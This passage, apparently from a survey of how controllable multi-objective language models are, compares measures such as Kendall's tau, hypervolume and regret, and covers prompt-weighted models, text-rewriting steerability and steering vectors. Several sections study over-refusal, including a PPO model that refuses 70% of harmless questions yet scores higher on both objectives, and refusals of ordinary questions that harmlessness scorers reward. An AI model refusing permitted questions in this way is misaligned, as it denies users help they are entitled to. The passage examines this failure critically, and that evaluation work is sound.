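The training scorer's mistake affects every measure calculated from its output. Suppose the training scorer puts all eleven settings in a sweep in the correct order, but the held-out scorer reverses the order of the five with harmlessness weights of 0.6 or more. Ten of the 55 pairs of settings are then out of order, so the controllability score from Bone Soup drops from 1.00 to 0.82 even though the answers are the same. Xie and colleagues and He and colleagues got their perfect ordering scores for this pair of objectives with HH-RLHF questions and the same harmlessness scorer, so some of the control they measured may have consisted of refusing harmless questions.

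Lee and colleagues consider BeaverTails the cleaner comparison because its questions are harmful and refusal is the correct response. But when nearly every question deserves a refusal, a model that has learned to refuse everything looks the same as one that can recognise harm. Testing harmlessness properly also requires ordinary questions.

*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) includes a test of this kind. For each objective, the researchers trained one model towards it and another away from it, then added an adjustable amount of the difference between their parameters to a base model. They compared versions trained with DPO and PPO, and counted refusals on harmless factual questions.

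| Llama-3.1-8B | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO version | 2.00 | 3.25 | 10% |
| PPO version | 2.47 | 5.93 | 70% |

The PPO version has higher scores on both objectives, so any measure based on those scores would favour it, even though few people would want an assistant that refuses 70% of harmless questions. The scorers in this experiment were larger and newer than the GPT-2 networks, so using a better scorer doesn't remove the need to check for refusals.

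### Changing only the prefix

A user might want to set weights for objectives that a model wasn't trained on. To test this, Lee and colleagues gave the prefix for humour and helpfulness to a MAESTRO model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness. They also did the reverse. They compared each model with the starting model, given the same prompts, and with a MAESTRO model trained on the tested pair.

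The starting model's answers barely changed with the weights. The transferred models covered a range four to five times as wide and traced most of a Pareto front. Lee and colleagues conclude that MAESTRO learns a general ability to follow stated preferences.

The experiment gives firmer support to a narrower conclusion, because the two pairs of objectives are similar. Both include helpfulness, so only one objective was new each time. The other two objectives, harmlessness and humour, both seem to favour short replies. The harmlessness scorer gave a high score to "Hi there.", and Lee and colleagues say that the humour scorer rewards brief, casual replies over long explanations. Their prompt's description of humour also asks the model to "keep it brief and casual". The helpfulness scorer tends to favour longer answers, so a model that had learned only to shorten its answers as the helpfulness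 weight fell could do fairly well on either pair.

One way to check would be to run the transferred model with its original harmlessness prefix and score the answers for humour. If the scores covered nearly the same range as with the humour prefix, the model would mostly be responding to the helpfulness weight. A pair with two new objectives, such as formality and optimism, would be a stricter test of transfer.

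### What a zero weight on harmlessness asks for

MAESTRO's answer to the hunting question was harmless enough with no weight on harmlessness, but the same setting also applies to dangerous requests, such as "How can I make a bomb?", the question Lee and colleagues use to illustrate their prefix.

A zero weight means the model should be indifferent to harm, not that it should seek harm. This distinction can change the answer about hunting, because the most helpful reply might include safety advice. It hardly matters for the bomb question, because a helpfulness scorer would probably rate instructions above a refusal.

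Under every measure covered so far, a model that supplies the instructions counts as following its weights. A refusal would lower the weighted sum at that setting and might put the sweep's results out of order. This is a reasonable way to measure control, because a test that also rewarded refusals couldn't distinguish a model with good limits from one that ignores its weights. But a high control score at this setting doesn't justify offering the setting to users. Karouzos and Aletras recommend testing the available settings for harmful outputs before deployment and restricting them where necessary.

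Requiring a minimum weight on harmlessness may not be enough. Suppose dangerous instructions score 0 for harmlessness and 1 for helpfulness, while a refusal scores 1 and 0.1. With a weight of 0.2 on harmlessness and 0.8 on helpfulness, the instructions have a weighted sum of 0.80 and the refusal 0.28. The refusal scores higher only when the harmlessness weight is above 0.47, and another question would need a different minimum.

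A more direct approach is to set a limit on harm itself and apply the weights only to answers within that limit. Mao and colleagues give a similar rule to an AI judge that compares answers at stated weights for helpfulness and verbosity. They tell the judge that unsafe or factually wrong content should lose, however well its length suits the user. With this limit, a zero weight would mean no caution beyond the minimum, which is much safer to let users choose.

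Some models remain cautious when harmlessness has zero weight, without being told to. Karouzos and Aletras asked LambdaMix about manipulation techniques in marketing. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declined and offered ethical strategies instead. At equal weights, it explained how scarcity creates urgency and warned against fake countdown timers. With no weight on harmlessness, it described price anchoring but still said that ethical marketing depends on transparency.

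| Weight on harmlessness | Harmlessness score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| 0 | 7.8 | 8.0 |

Harmlessness rose when its weight fell from 0.5 to 0, which would count as a fault under an ordering measure. But the user who gave harmlessness zero weight got the most helpful of the three answers, as that user wanted. The user with equal weights was poorly served, because the model could write an answer that scored higher on both objectives.

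The refusal at the other extreme of the weighting in the hunting example is also acceptable, since helpfulness has zero weight there. But it has the same weakness as the yogurt refusals, because a reply about licences and safe handling of firearms would have been more useful and, to most people, no more harmful.

### What people have judged

Researchers could test whether readers notice a change in the weights by showing them two answers from the same model to the same question, written under different weights, and asking which is more helpful or more harmless. Several human studies of steerable models come close, but none described here tests numerical weights over competing objectives.

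*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used preferences that were either on or off. A user could ask for an explanation suited to a child or a PhD student, a concise or detailed answer, and a friendly or unfriendly tone, which gives eight combinations. Twenty-four crowdworkers compared answers from six methods. In their judgments, a model trained with the preferences in its prompt won 58.7% of its comparisons on average, while one made by merging separately trained models won 55.3%. GPT-4 ranked the merged model first, with 55.2%, and gave the prompted model 52.5%. GPT-4 had also supplied the training labels, so this is another case in which the ranking changed when the judge came from outside the training process.

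*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* used human evaluation for only one setting. Participants ranked the method's answers against those of three baselines and preferred them for helpfulness by a wide margin. Only reward models scored answers across different strengths, so the human rankings support the method's quality but not its controllability.

*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers could see the effect of steering. The researchers steered a small Llama model towards one of four values, such as social justice or scientific accuracy, in answers about climate policy. Annotators saw a steered and an unsteered answer to the same question and chose the one that emphasised a named value more, or called it a tie.

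| Value that annotators looked for | Simple steering | Corrected steering |
|---|---|---|
| The requested value | 15% | 33% |
| One of the other values | 12% | 14% |

The figures are the share of comparisons in which annotators chose the steered answer. With the corrected method, annotators chose it more than twice as often for the requested value as for the others, so the steering had a visible and fairly specific effect. But in two thirds of comparisons they saw no difference or chose the unsteered answer. These were requests for a single value at full strength, and a change from 0.6 to 0.7 should be much harder to see. Pan and colleagues do not claim that readers can reliably tell apart answers produced with nearby weights.

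Studies of a single quality use a better design for detecting gradual change. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), people compared answers from one method at different strengths, with more emotional expression expected at higher strengths. Their judgements broadly matched GPT-4o's, although their preferences were less one-sided. In *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (2024), annotators picked the more intense of two sentences at rates close to those predicted from the difference between the sentences' AI-based ratings. With only one quality, annotators have no trade-off to judge, but the same design would work for two.

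Studies of interfaces instead measure whether people find controls such as sliders useful. A slider can be useful even if the output doesn't change in proportion to its numbers. Participants in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) could create sliders and other controls for a model's output. On average, they rated the system 6.42 for getting closer to the output they wanted, compared with 3.58 for the baseline. *DimSteer* (2026) compared style sliders with ordinary prompting among 16 people, looking at effort and their sense of control.

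In the missing experiment, readers would pick which of two answers came from the setting with more weight on harmlessness. Readers who couldn't tell would be right about half the time, and about 200 independent comparisons would usually be enough to distinguish a 60% success rate from guessing. Repeating this for weight differences of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 would show how much the weights have to change before readers notice. Including harmless questions would also show whether readers regard an unnecessary refusal as the safer answer.

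## Text rewriting with measured attributes: overshoot and side effects

Most people who want a different answer from a language model ask for it in words, for example for a more formal and slightly shorter version, instead of setting weights. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025; published at AAAI 2026) tests how well general-purpose models carry out such requests. It measures each text with formulas instead of reward models and gives every request a definite target, which shows how far each output missed and in which direction.

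### Texts and goals as points

The test covers four attributes. Chang and colleagues measured each attribute in 8,303 texts from news sites, novels, Reddit posts and television recaps, then rescaled its scores so that the middle 95% run from 0 to 1.

| Attribute | Measure | Value at 0 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | Flesch–Kincaid school grade, from sentence length and syllables per word | 2.8 | 12.9 |
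| Formality | share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles against pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections | 40.4 | 69.1 |
| Lexical diversity | average length of a stretch of text before its words repeat too often | 44.8 | 128.5 |
| Length | number of words | 78 | 1,509 |

Each text and each goal is a point with four coordinates. A change of 0.1 is about one school grade on the reading difficulty coordinate, or 143 words on the length coordinate.

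For each of 64 source texts, the researchers drew 32 goals. Each goal raises or lowers three randomly chosen attributes by 0.1 to 0.7 and keeps the fourth unchanged. Sampling evenly includes combinations that are rare in chat logs, where people often ask for text that is more formal and longer but seldom for text that is more formal and shorter. A benchmark built from those logs would mostly contain the common request, so it would rarely penalize a model that always lengthens a text when making it more formal. However, with even sampling, the average no longer describes a typical user's experience.

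The researchers use a template to turn each goal into an instruction such as "make it much more formal", with "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for those above 0.5. Before calculating errors, they sort goals and outputs into the same bands, so that a model isn't penalized for guessing how large a change "slightly" means.

### Splitting the error

Let s be the source text's point, g the goal and o the output. The *steering error* is the distance ‖g − o‖. Chang and colleagues split the gap g − o into a part along the requested direction, from s to g, and a part at right angles to it:

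miscalibration = (length of the part along the request) / ‖g − s‖

orthogonality = (length of the part at right angles) / ‖o − s‖

*Miscalibration* measures how far a rewrite overshoots or undershoots the requested change, as a fraction of that change. *Orthogonality* measures *side effects* and equals the sine of the angle between the requested change and the actual change.

Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.4. The user asks for a reading difficulty of 0.7 and doesn't mention formality. The table gives five possible outputs (ignoring the bands).

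| Output | Difficulty | Formality | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too hard, and more formal | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Right difficulty, but more formal | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Half the requested change | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Copy of the source | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Easier to read | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0 |

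The second and third outputs have the same steering error for quite different reasons, which is why splitting the error into components is useful. The last two rows show that orthogonality is not enough on its own, because a model can score a perfect zero by doing nothing or by doing the opposite of what the user asked.

When a request names several attributes, orthogonality also measures more than side effects. Suppose a text has difficulty 0.3 and formality 0.6, a user asks for (0.6, 0.2), and the model returns (0.6, 0.5). Difficulty matches the request, but formality has fallen by 0.1 instead of 0.4. Orthogonality is 0.57 even though there are no unrequested attributes, because the model made the two requested changes in the wrong proportion. In the main test, three of the four attributes are part of every request, so a high score there could come largely from uneven compliance.

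### How far the models missed

The models were several generations of GPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, along with Llama 3, Qwen3, versions of DeepSeek-R1, and OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini. Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452 and GPT-4.1 had 0.429, while picking goal levels at random gave 0.770. A more informative baseline is a model that returns every text unchanged, which would have an error of roughly 0.65 to 0.7 under the sampling rules. Compared with that baseline, these two models removed only about a third of the error.

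Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Orthogonality hardly improved with size or model generation. The best median, from Llama-3.3-70B, was 0.718, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees between the change the user requested and the change the model made.

Chang and colleagues attribute the high steering errors mainly to side effects. Because the score mixes different things together, their better evidence is a plot of requests that mentioned reading difficulty but not formality. It shows that when Llama-3.3-70B made a text harder to read, it usually made it more formal too. The model's steering error was also larger on requests that went against this pattern (harder but less formal, or easier but more formal), at 0.535 compared with 0.404 for requests that followed it.

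This gap is also the best argument for sampling goals evenly. The researchers checked whether sampling mattered by drawing the source texts without balancing them, and the results barely changed, but they still sampled the goals evenly. If the goals had come from chat logs, the easier combinations would probably have made up most of the test.

### Prompts, repeated sampling and reinforcement learning

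Rewording the prompt brought the amount of change slightly closer to what was requested. With Llama-3.1-8B, adding concrete editing advice and removing the instruction not to change anything else lowered median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Orthogonality stayed high under every prompt.

*Best-of-N sampling* has the model write N versions and keeps the one with the lowest steering error. With N = 4, Llama-3.1-8B reached a median error of 0.404 and beat a single attempt by any other model in the study, including GPT-4.1. After that, each doubling of N lowered the error by at most 0.031, so even 128 attempts can't have brought it much below 0.25. The researchers selected versions with the same formula they used for the final score. This is a fair way to test whether the model can produce a good rewrite at all, and the results show that it can but rarely does.

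They then trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning, rewarding lower steering error. This experiment used only reading difficulty and formality, and each request named one of them, so orthogonality does measure unrequested change here. The table gives averages over 1,024 requests on new texts.

| Model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
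| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained on the full steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on the full error cut it by 60%, well past best-of-128. Nearly all of the gain came from making the requested change. Before training, average miscalibration was 0.986, about what the model would have scored by returning each text untouched, and it did in fact copy the source word for word in 13% of cases. Copies count as having no side effects. If they are left out, the untrained model's average orthogonality is about 0.17, against 0.16 after training, when copying had stopped. So side effects stayed about where they were. (The paper's text puts the trained model at 0.121, but that is the best-of-128 figure.)

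Chang and colleagues also credit the training with separating the two attributes, because orthogonality became almost equal for requests that followed the usual correlation and requests that went against it. But the gap closed mostly because the easy requests, those that followed the correlation, got worse. Their orthogonality rose from 0.216 to 0.322, while orthogonality for requests against the correlation fell only from 0.330 to 0.317. Some of the rise may have happened because the model stopped copying.

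In two of the published rewrites, the trained model's changes to sentence length offset its changes to vocabulary. Asked to make a Reddit post more formal and easier to read, it used longer words but cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5. Formality rose, while the reading grade fell from 6.0 to 5.8. The untrained model raised the grade to 13.2. Asked to make a news story much more informal, the trained model filled it with phrases like "all like super angry", and the average sentence grew from 23 words to 33. The reading-grade formula adds 0.39 of a grade for each extra word per sentence, so the grade rose from 9.9 to 12.6 even though the words were simpler.

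It is doubtful that a reader would find that second text harder. Formulas are exact and anyone can check them, but their weakness is that they measure surface features. As a check, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B compare originals with rewrites. It agreed with the formulas 73% of the time on which text was harder to read and 67% of the time on lexical diversity, where guessing would give about 50%.

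### Models from the GPT-5 generation

Two studies from 2026 asked newer models for graded changes, though neither used this framework. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) had models answer 98 scientific questions at five levels of complexity, from college student to senior researcher. They measured jargon (the share of words missing from a list of 3,000 familiar ones), the number of separate facts, and length. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each measure rose at all four steps.

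| Model | Jargon | Facts | Length | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 32 | 98 | 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 13 | 14 | 77 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 43 | 100 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking | 46 | 33 | 87 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18 | 24 | 99 | 6 |

This test is demanding because one reversed step fails the whole set, and a random order would pass less than 1% of the time. The models clearly responded to the levels, but they separated the first two well and the later ones poorly. At the last step, GPT-5.1 raised the share of jargon for only 28% of questions. Only length increased reliably in all the models. Using audiences that differed more, from a child to an expert, raised most of the scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking reached 80% on jargon.

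Panigrahi and August also gave 16 people a slider with five such levels. Thirteen liked the flexibility, but ten wanted the levels to be more distinct. There is little other evidence on whether readers notice the difference between adjacent settings, and these results come from interviews rather than a blind comparison.

The other study, *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite fault, with models exaggerating the differences between reading levels. The models had to write passages at five levels, each defined as a band of school grades. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash landed in the requested band 32% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 21%. Passages were about 2 to 3 grades too easy at the two easiest levels and 9 to 12 grades too hard at the two hardest. The rank correlation between requested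 and obtained levels could be nearly perfect even though most outputs missed their target.

Such a regular error is easy to correct once it is measured. Zhou and colleagues put the model in a loop in which ordinary code calculates the reading grade, prompts the model to change words or sentences, and keeps an edit only if the grade has moved closer to the band and the names, numbers and keywords are still there. GPT-5 mini then hit the band 92.5% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 98.8%, with fewer than two rounds of editing on average. This takes far less computation than generating 128 complete rewrites. The results aren't quite comparable with those from single prompts, because the loop began from existing passages and the single prompts from nothing. The loop also keeps editing until the text meets the criterion that defines success, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the result is close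 to tautological as a claim about how hard the text is to read. The content check also wouldn't catch a change from "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent".

All of these models date from 2025, and later ones may well do better.

### What carries over to preference weights

The loop works because code can compare each draft with a numeric target, like the requested levels in Controllable Preference Optimization. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 don't provide such a target until someone has estimated the Pareto front.

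A tester could build a target from reference models trained separately at each weight setting. Suppose these reach rewards of (0.6, 0.6) at equal weights and (0.8, 0.4) at weights of (0.7, 0.3). If the model under test goes from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.65, 0.55), its rewards are in the right order, so it gets a perfect result on every ordering score. But its miscalibration is 0.75, because it made only a quarter of the target change. Miscalibration would therefore catch the timid agent from the fishing example and measure how timid it is.

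Steering error increases with distance from the reference, even when the model does better than the reference. If the model returned (0.9, 0.5) at the second setting, it would beat the reference on both objectives and still have a steering error of 0.14. Penalizing overshoot makes sense for length or formality, since a user who wants 300 words doesn't want 400, but not for helpfulness. The main limit on borrowing the framework is that it suits qualities that have a right amount, while most reward models score qualities that users want to maximize.

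Checking for side effects on attributes the user didn't ask to change carries over better, but it needs some care. Weights sum to 1, so with two objectives, changing one weight always changes the other. With three, a tester can hold one weight fixed and shift the other two, but even a model that maximises the weighted reward exactly may then have good reason to change the reward whose weight was fixed. It is simpler to track qualities that have no weight, such as length, factual accuracy or refusals of harmless questions. The yogurt refusals that Lee and colleagues found are a side effect of this kind, and no score based only on the weighted rewards would have revealed them.

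Tests of preference weights could also sample their questions evenly. Sweeps already space their weights evenly, but they take questions in the proportions found in a dataset. A test of harmlessness could instead include as many harmless questions as dangerous ones, whatever their share in real chats.

### Steering vectors

Developers can also change the model's internal activity instead of the prompt, as Adila and colleagues did with AlignEZ. A *steering vector* is the difference between a model's average activations on answers that have some trait and on answers that lack it. Adding a multiple of that vector to its activations while the model writes should bring out the trait. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown tested this with 36 traits of writing style on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (July 2026).

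For each trait, they had the model answer everyday questions with and without the trait, took the difference, and searched for the layer and strength that produced the most of the trait while keeping the text coherent. GPT-4.1 mini graded the trait and coherence from 0 to 100, and coherence had to score at least 75. Traits that affect a whole text, such as bullet points or a formal tone, worked well in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format and conditional phrasing were among the worst in both.

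Many vectors had weaker effects when the task changed from short questions to emails and summaries, and the drop was larger for summaries. Some of the drop may come from the grading, because a different model, GPT-4o, graded these tasks on a different scale. The vector for tweet style, however, worked better on the new tasks.

The results for two vectors at once are the most relevant to mixing objectives this way. The table shows how much the average trait score changes compared with steering for one trait at a time, and how coherent the text is.

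| How the vectors combine | Qwen: trait score | Qwen: coherence | Llama: trait score | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added, after removing their overlap | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Applied at different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Averaged at their tuned strengths | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Scaled to equal length and averaged, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
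| Scaled to equal length and averaged, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method weakened the traits, and the first three also made the text incoherent. With four traits at once, most methods produced little or no sign of them in emails and summaries, even though the benchmark's designers had chosen each set of four to be compatible. Averaging causes part of this decline, because at a fixed overall strength, each of four vectors gets half the push that each of two would get. Subbiah and colleagues acknowledge that the strength probably needs retuning whenever the number of traits changes. But this dilution can't explain the first two rows, where the traits weakened even though the vectors kept roughly their full strength.

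The study shows that a tester should grade coherence alongside the objectives. It never varied the balance between traits, so it doesn't show whether a 70:30 mix would produce more of the first trait than a 30:70 mix. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models* (Xu, 2026) reports that steering methods often control behaviour less well at finer-grained levels.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering three open models towards each of 67 behaviours affected the others. Side effects were common and often asymmetric, meaning that steering towards one behaviour affected a second differently than steering towards the second affected the first. Their size depended mainly on the target behaviour, and the researchers could predict their direction from the unsteered model's activations much better than simple baselines could. A tester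 who can't measure every unweighted quality could use such forecasts to decide which ones to check.

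## Four models scored by every measure

The studies so far tested different models with different formulas, so when two scores disagree, it is hard to tell whether the models or the formulas explain the difference. Scoring the same results with every formula rules out the models as the cause. The four models below are invented, and each answers at five weight settings. The table gives the two rewards at each setting, with the weighted sum in brackets.

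| First weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1, 0.9 (0.90) | 0.75, 0.75 (0.75) | 0.490, 0.510 (0.5100) | 0.9, 0.1 (0.10) |
| 0.25 | 0.4, 0.8 (0.70) | 0.75, 0.75 (0.75) | 0.495, 0.505 (0.5025) | 0.8, 0.4 (0.50) |
| 0.5 | 0.6, 0.6 (0.60) | 0.75, 0.75 (0.75) | 0.500, 0.500 (0.5000) | 0.6, 0.6 (0.60) |
| 0.75 | 0.8, 0.4 (0.70) | 0.75, 0.75 (0.75) | 0.505, 0.495 (0.5025) | 0.4, 0.8 (0.50) |
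| 1 | 0.9, 0.1 (0.90) | 0.75, 0.75 (0.75) | 0.510, 0.490 (0.5100) | 0.1, 0.9 (0.10) |

Model A responds to its weights as most users would hope. Model B does not respond to them. Model C's results change in the right direction, but only slightly, and Model D gives A's results in reverse order.

### Calculating the scores

Measured from (0, 0), A's hypervolume is the area of a staircase-shaped region, 0.1×0.9 + 0.3×0.8 + 0.2×0.6 + 0.2×0.4 + 0.1×0.1 = 0.54. D has the same five reward vectors, so it has the same hypervolume. B covers a single 0.75 × 0.75 square, with an area of about 0.56. C's rectangles overlap so much that together they cover only 0.26.

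The inner product score is the average of the bracketed figures. For A, that is (0.90 + 0.70 + 0.60 + 0.70 + 0.90)/5 = 0.76, and for D it is (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.60 + 0.50 + 0.10)/5 = 0.36. The lowest weighted sum is the smallest bracketed figure in each column.

Kendall's tau compares the five settings in ten pairs. A and C put all ten in the right order and score 1, while D reverses all ten and scores −1. B's pairs are all ties, so the usual version of tau, which adjusts for ties, divides zero by zero.

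| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Inner product score | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.505 | 0.36 |
| Kendall's tau | 1 | undefined | 1 | −1 |
| Lowest weighted sum | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Range of the first reward | 0.80 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.80 |

### Where the scores go wrong

A and D have the same hypervolume because the formula doesn't use the weights. Someone who asks D for the second objective alone gets a reward of 0.1 on it, although D can reach 0.9.

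Tau is the same for A and C, although A's first reward changes forty times as much. De las Heras Molins and colleagues set two requirements for controllability: returns should depend on the weights in a structured way, and different weights should produce measurably different returns. They propose rank correlation as a measure that satisfies both. C meets the first requirement and gets a perfect score, but a tester could easily fail to detect any difference between its neighbouring settings.

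B ignores its weights but still beats A on three of the four measures that Lee and colleagues use: hypervolume, the lowest weighted sum, and the gap between the best- and worst-served settings, which is 0 for B and 0.30 for A.

B's lead on hypervolume depends on the reference point. With the point at (−0.1, −0.1), A leads by 0.73 to 0.72, because moving the point outwards adds more area to a wide front than to a narrow one. Lee and colleagues set the point a tenth of the range below the worst result of any method on each objective. For these four models, that gives (0.02, 0.02), and B leads. Adding a fifth model with a single result of (0, 0) would move the point to (−0.09, −0.09) and put A ahead.

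B's score varies the most across the ordering formulas. Bone Soup's controllability score gives B 0 because it counts ties as failures. The tau formula printed by He and colleagues also gives 0, though the software function they use would return no number. GraphAllocBench's ordering score gives B the maximum. Anyone comparing ordering scores for models that may have collapsed needs to know how each formula treats ties.

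Cosine similarity does better than most measures on this example. It averages 0.99 for A, 0.85 for C, 0.84 for B and 0.53 for D. It correctly ranks A highest and D lowest, but it hardly separates a model that responds slightly from one that doesn't respond.

### Regret: what a user could gain by misstating the weights

A user of D would soon learn to ask for the opposite of what they want. *Regret* measures how much that would help. For a user whose true weights are w, it is the weighted sum the user could gain by stating different weights:

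regret(w) = max over all settings v in the sweep of w·r(v) − w·r(w)

With all the weight on the second objective, D's weighted sum is 0.10. If the user instead claimed to care only about the first objective, D would return (0.1, 0.9), which is worth 0.90 to this user, so the regret is 0.80. The regret is 0.20 at a first weight of 0.25 and 0 at equal weights. Averaged over the sweep, D's regret is (0.80 + 0.20 + 0 + 0.20 + 0.80)/5 = 0.40.

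C's average regret is only 0.001. A user with a first weight of 0.25 gets 0.5025 but could get 0.505 by stating 0, and a user with a first weight of 0.75 could also gain 0.0025. A and B have zero regret, because A's users already get the best of its five results for their weights, and B's users can't change their results by misstating their weights.

Average regret also equals the expected utility proposed by Zintgraf and colleagues minus the inner product score. For D, that is 0.76 − 0.36 = 0.40. Expected utility counts results that the agent could have delivered but didn't, so subtracting what it did deliver leaves the utility lost through its choices. Lee and colleagues report the inner product score without expected utility, and de las Heras Molins and colleagues do the reverse, so neither paper's tables are enough to calculate regret, though the raw results of any sweep are.

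Regret avoids a problem that rank correlation has with three objectives. In the earlier example of the plain answer and the joke, the model would score lower on rank correlation even though its regret is zero. With two objectives, zero regret throughout a sweep also guarantees that neither reward falls when its weight rises, by the same argument as for an exact maximiser.

The measure assumes that users want to maximise a weighted sum. A user whose true wood weight is 0.7 gets a result worth 58 from the proportional fisherman, but would get one worth 66 by stating a weight of 0.9. The fisherman's average regret over the five weights is 3.2, even though he matches the proportions exactly.

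Zero regret doesn't show that a model is good either. A model's regret is at most its shortfall from the best weighted sum attainable at the same weights, because any result it gives at one setting is also attainable at the others. So D falls short by at least 0.80 when the first weight is 0. But A has no regret at equal weights, where its weighted sum is 0.60, even though B's result shows that 0.75 may be possible.

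LambdaMix's answers to one marketing question give an example of regret. With equal weights, the model's answer had a weighted sum of 5.75. The answer it wrote with no weight on harmlessness would have scored 7.9 under those equal weights, so the regret was 2.15. It would take averages over many questions to tell whether users of LambdaMix should misstate their weights.

### Why B may suit many users better than A

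When the first weight is 0.25 or 0.75, B's weighted sum is 0.05 higher than A's, and when the weights are equal, it is 0.15 higher. A's weighted sum is higher only when the first weight is 0 or 1, by 0.15 in each case.

For a user with a first weight w of 0.25 or less, the best of A's five results is (0.1, 0.9), which is worth 0.9 − 0.8w. This is less than B's 0.75 when w is above 0.1875. By symmetry, everyone with a first weight between about 0.19 and 0.81 does better with B, even if they can choose freely among A's results. If users' weights were spread evenly from 0 to 1, 62.5% of users would be in this range.

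A's higher inner product score comes from the choice of settings. Two of the five are at the extremes, where A is strongest, but a sweep of eleven settings would also have only two at the extremes. If A gave the best of its five results at each of the eleven settings, its average would fall to 0.74, below B's 0.75. Inner product scores from sweeps with different numbers of settings are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

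PPO in the battle game is a real example of B. It played so well that its fixed behaviour would have satisfied almost any weights. But B doesn't help someone who needs as much as possible of one objective, and it can't be adjusted when a user's priorities change.

A developer with both models could use A's results at the two ends of the sweep and B's in between. The average weighted sum would rise to 0.81, with zero regret, and no user in the sweep would be worse off than with A or B alone. But the three tied results in the middle would lower tau to 0.7 under the printed formula, so this combination would rank below C on tau.

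### How the real studies differ

The next table compares the evaluations behind these measures. "Training reward models" means the same networks scored the answers in both training and testing.

| Method tested | What the user supplies | What counts as following | Who or what scores | Settings | Unseen weights tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards-in-Context | Weights, converted to target scores | No separate criterion; readers judge from plots | Training reward models | 11 | Not separately |
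| Controllable Preference Optimization | A target level for each objective | A grade close to the requested level | GPT-4, with a human check | 5 levels, or 2 for harmlessness | No weights used |
| Bone Soup | Weights, converted to merging coefficients | Pairs of settings in the right order on every objective | Training reward models; GPT-4 for one pair of objectives | 11, or 66 for three objectives | Yes, since most merges have no training run of their own |
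| MO-ODPO | Weights in the prompt | Evenly spread points on a plot | Training reward models; Gemini at two settings | 11 | No |
| Multi-Objective Control | Weights in the prompt | High Kendall's tau | Training reward models | 11 | Yes, four groups of five |
| MOPPO, in games | Weights as a network input | High Spearman's rho for each objective | The games' own rewards | 30 | Not separately |
| MAESTRO | Weights in the prompt | High weighted sums, including at the worst-served setting | Training reward models, then held-out ones | 11, or 13 for three objectives | Not separately |
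| General models rewriting text | A request in words | Small distance from the target | Formulas | 32 goals for each of 64 texts | No weights used |

Which of the four invented models is best depends on the criterion used from the third column. A and C tie for best on tau and rho, while B has the lowest weighted sum and is best by that criterion.

The last column needs some interpretation for MAESTRO and MOPPO because they draw their training weights from a continuous range. Nearly every test setting is therefore new in a strict sense but close to settings used in training. For these methods, it is more useful to ask how a model behaves at weights far from those it was trained on most often.

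### The same baselines in different papers

The Bone Soup experiments tested Rewarded Soups and Rewards-in-Context, as did He and colleagues. Both used Llama-2 7B, questions from HH-RLHF and the same scorers. The table compares their ordering scores. The numbers of failed pairs are calculated from the published scores.

| Objectives | Method | Controllability, Bone Soup experiments | Failed pairs | Tau, He and colleagues | Failed pairs |
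|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, helpful | Rewarded Soups | 0.84 | 9 of 55 | 0.96 | 1 of 55 |
| | Rewards-in-Context | 0.85 | 8 of 55 | 0.91 | 2 of 45 |
| Humorous, helpful | Rewarded Soups | 1.00 | 0 of 55 | 1.00 | 0 of 55 |
| | Rewards-in-Context | 0.80 | 11 of 55 | 0.78 | 6 of 55 |

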